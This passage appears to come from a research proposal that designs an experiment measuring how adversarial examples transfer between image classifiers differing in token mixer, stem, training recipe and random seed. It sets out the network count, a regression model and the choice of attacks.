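| Token mixing | Self-attention; 7 × 7 depthwise convolution; MLP across all positions |
| Stem | 16 × 16 patches; four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 |
| Recipe | ConvNeXt's recipe; the same without Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing |

Both stems turn a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid, so the rest of the network can stay the same. All versions would have the same width, number of blocks, channel MLPs and layer normalization, and the grid would stay the same size throughout. The second recipe leaves out the steps that mix or soften labels, since those steps reduced transfer in experiments by Zhang's group, but keeps the other augmentation. Removing all augmentation would probably lower accuracy more in the transformers and MLP models than in the convolutional ones, and the effect of those gaps would be hard to separate from the effect of the recipe.

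With three random seeds for each of the 12 combinations, the experiment needs 36 networks. Testing every network's adversarial examples on all the others gives 1,260 results, one for each direction of each pair. Of these, 72 involve networks that differ only in seed, 216 only in mixer, 108 only in stem and 108 only in recipe. The drop in transfer from the seed-only group to each of the other three measures the effect of one property.

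A regression can then use all the results. Let r be the transfer rate from source s to target t, and fit

log( r / (1 − r) ) = a_s + b_t + β_M M + β_P P + β_R R.

M, P and R equal 1 if the two networks share a mixer, a stem or a recipe, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The term a_s accounts for how well attacks from a source generally transfer, and b_t for how easy a target is to fool. Without them, a generally robust target could look dissimilar to every source. The three β values measure how much each shared property helps transfer. Further terms for combinations, such as a shared mixer and a shared recipe, would test whether the effects add up or overlap as they did with adversarial training.

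Repeated seeds matter because the individual images that transfer can vary even when the average does not. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared two VGG-19 sources that differed only in their random weights. Their results matched for 80% of untargeted perturbations overall, but for only 27% after excluding cases with no transfer. The 1,260 results are not independent, since each network appears in 70 of them, so uncertainty estimates should resample whole networks.

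The experiment should use at least two attacks, because TA-Bench showed that a stronger attack can reverse a comparison. PGD with 50 steps at 8/255 would allow comparison with SAT. A targeted attack at 16/255 would also be useful because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual untargeted test at that budget can overestimate genuine transfer. All the networks should receive the test images at the same size and classify them correctly before the attack.

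If sharing a stem improves transfer, shifting each adversarial image by 8 pixels before it reaches the target could show why, because the shift would misalign the patch borders of source and target. If transfer then fell sharply between two networks with patches but not between two with convolutional stems, that would mean the perturbation depends on the patch grid itself. If it fell equally for both pairs, that would suggest the benefit comes from something else that the stem changes during training.

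The answer would still depend on which options are compared. Replacing the second recipe with adversarial training would make the recipe look far more important, and replacing the convolutional stem with 14-pixel patches would probably make the stem look less important. A property can also have a large effect and still be a poor predictor in practice. If nearly all the networks an attacker meets share a recipe, knowing the recipe won't help tell easy targets from hard ones.

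Training enough networks for this design is feasible. Hwang's group trained about twice as many, 74 ResNet-50s and ViT-Ss, just to measure the effects of random seeds and optimizer settings.
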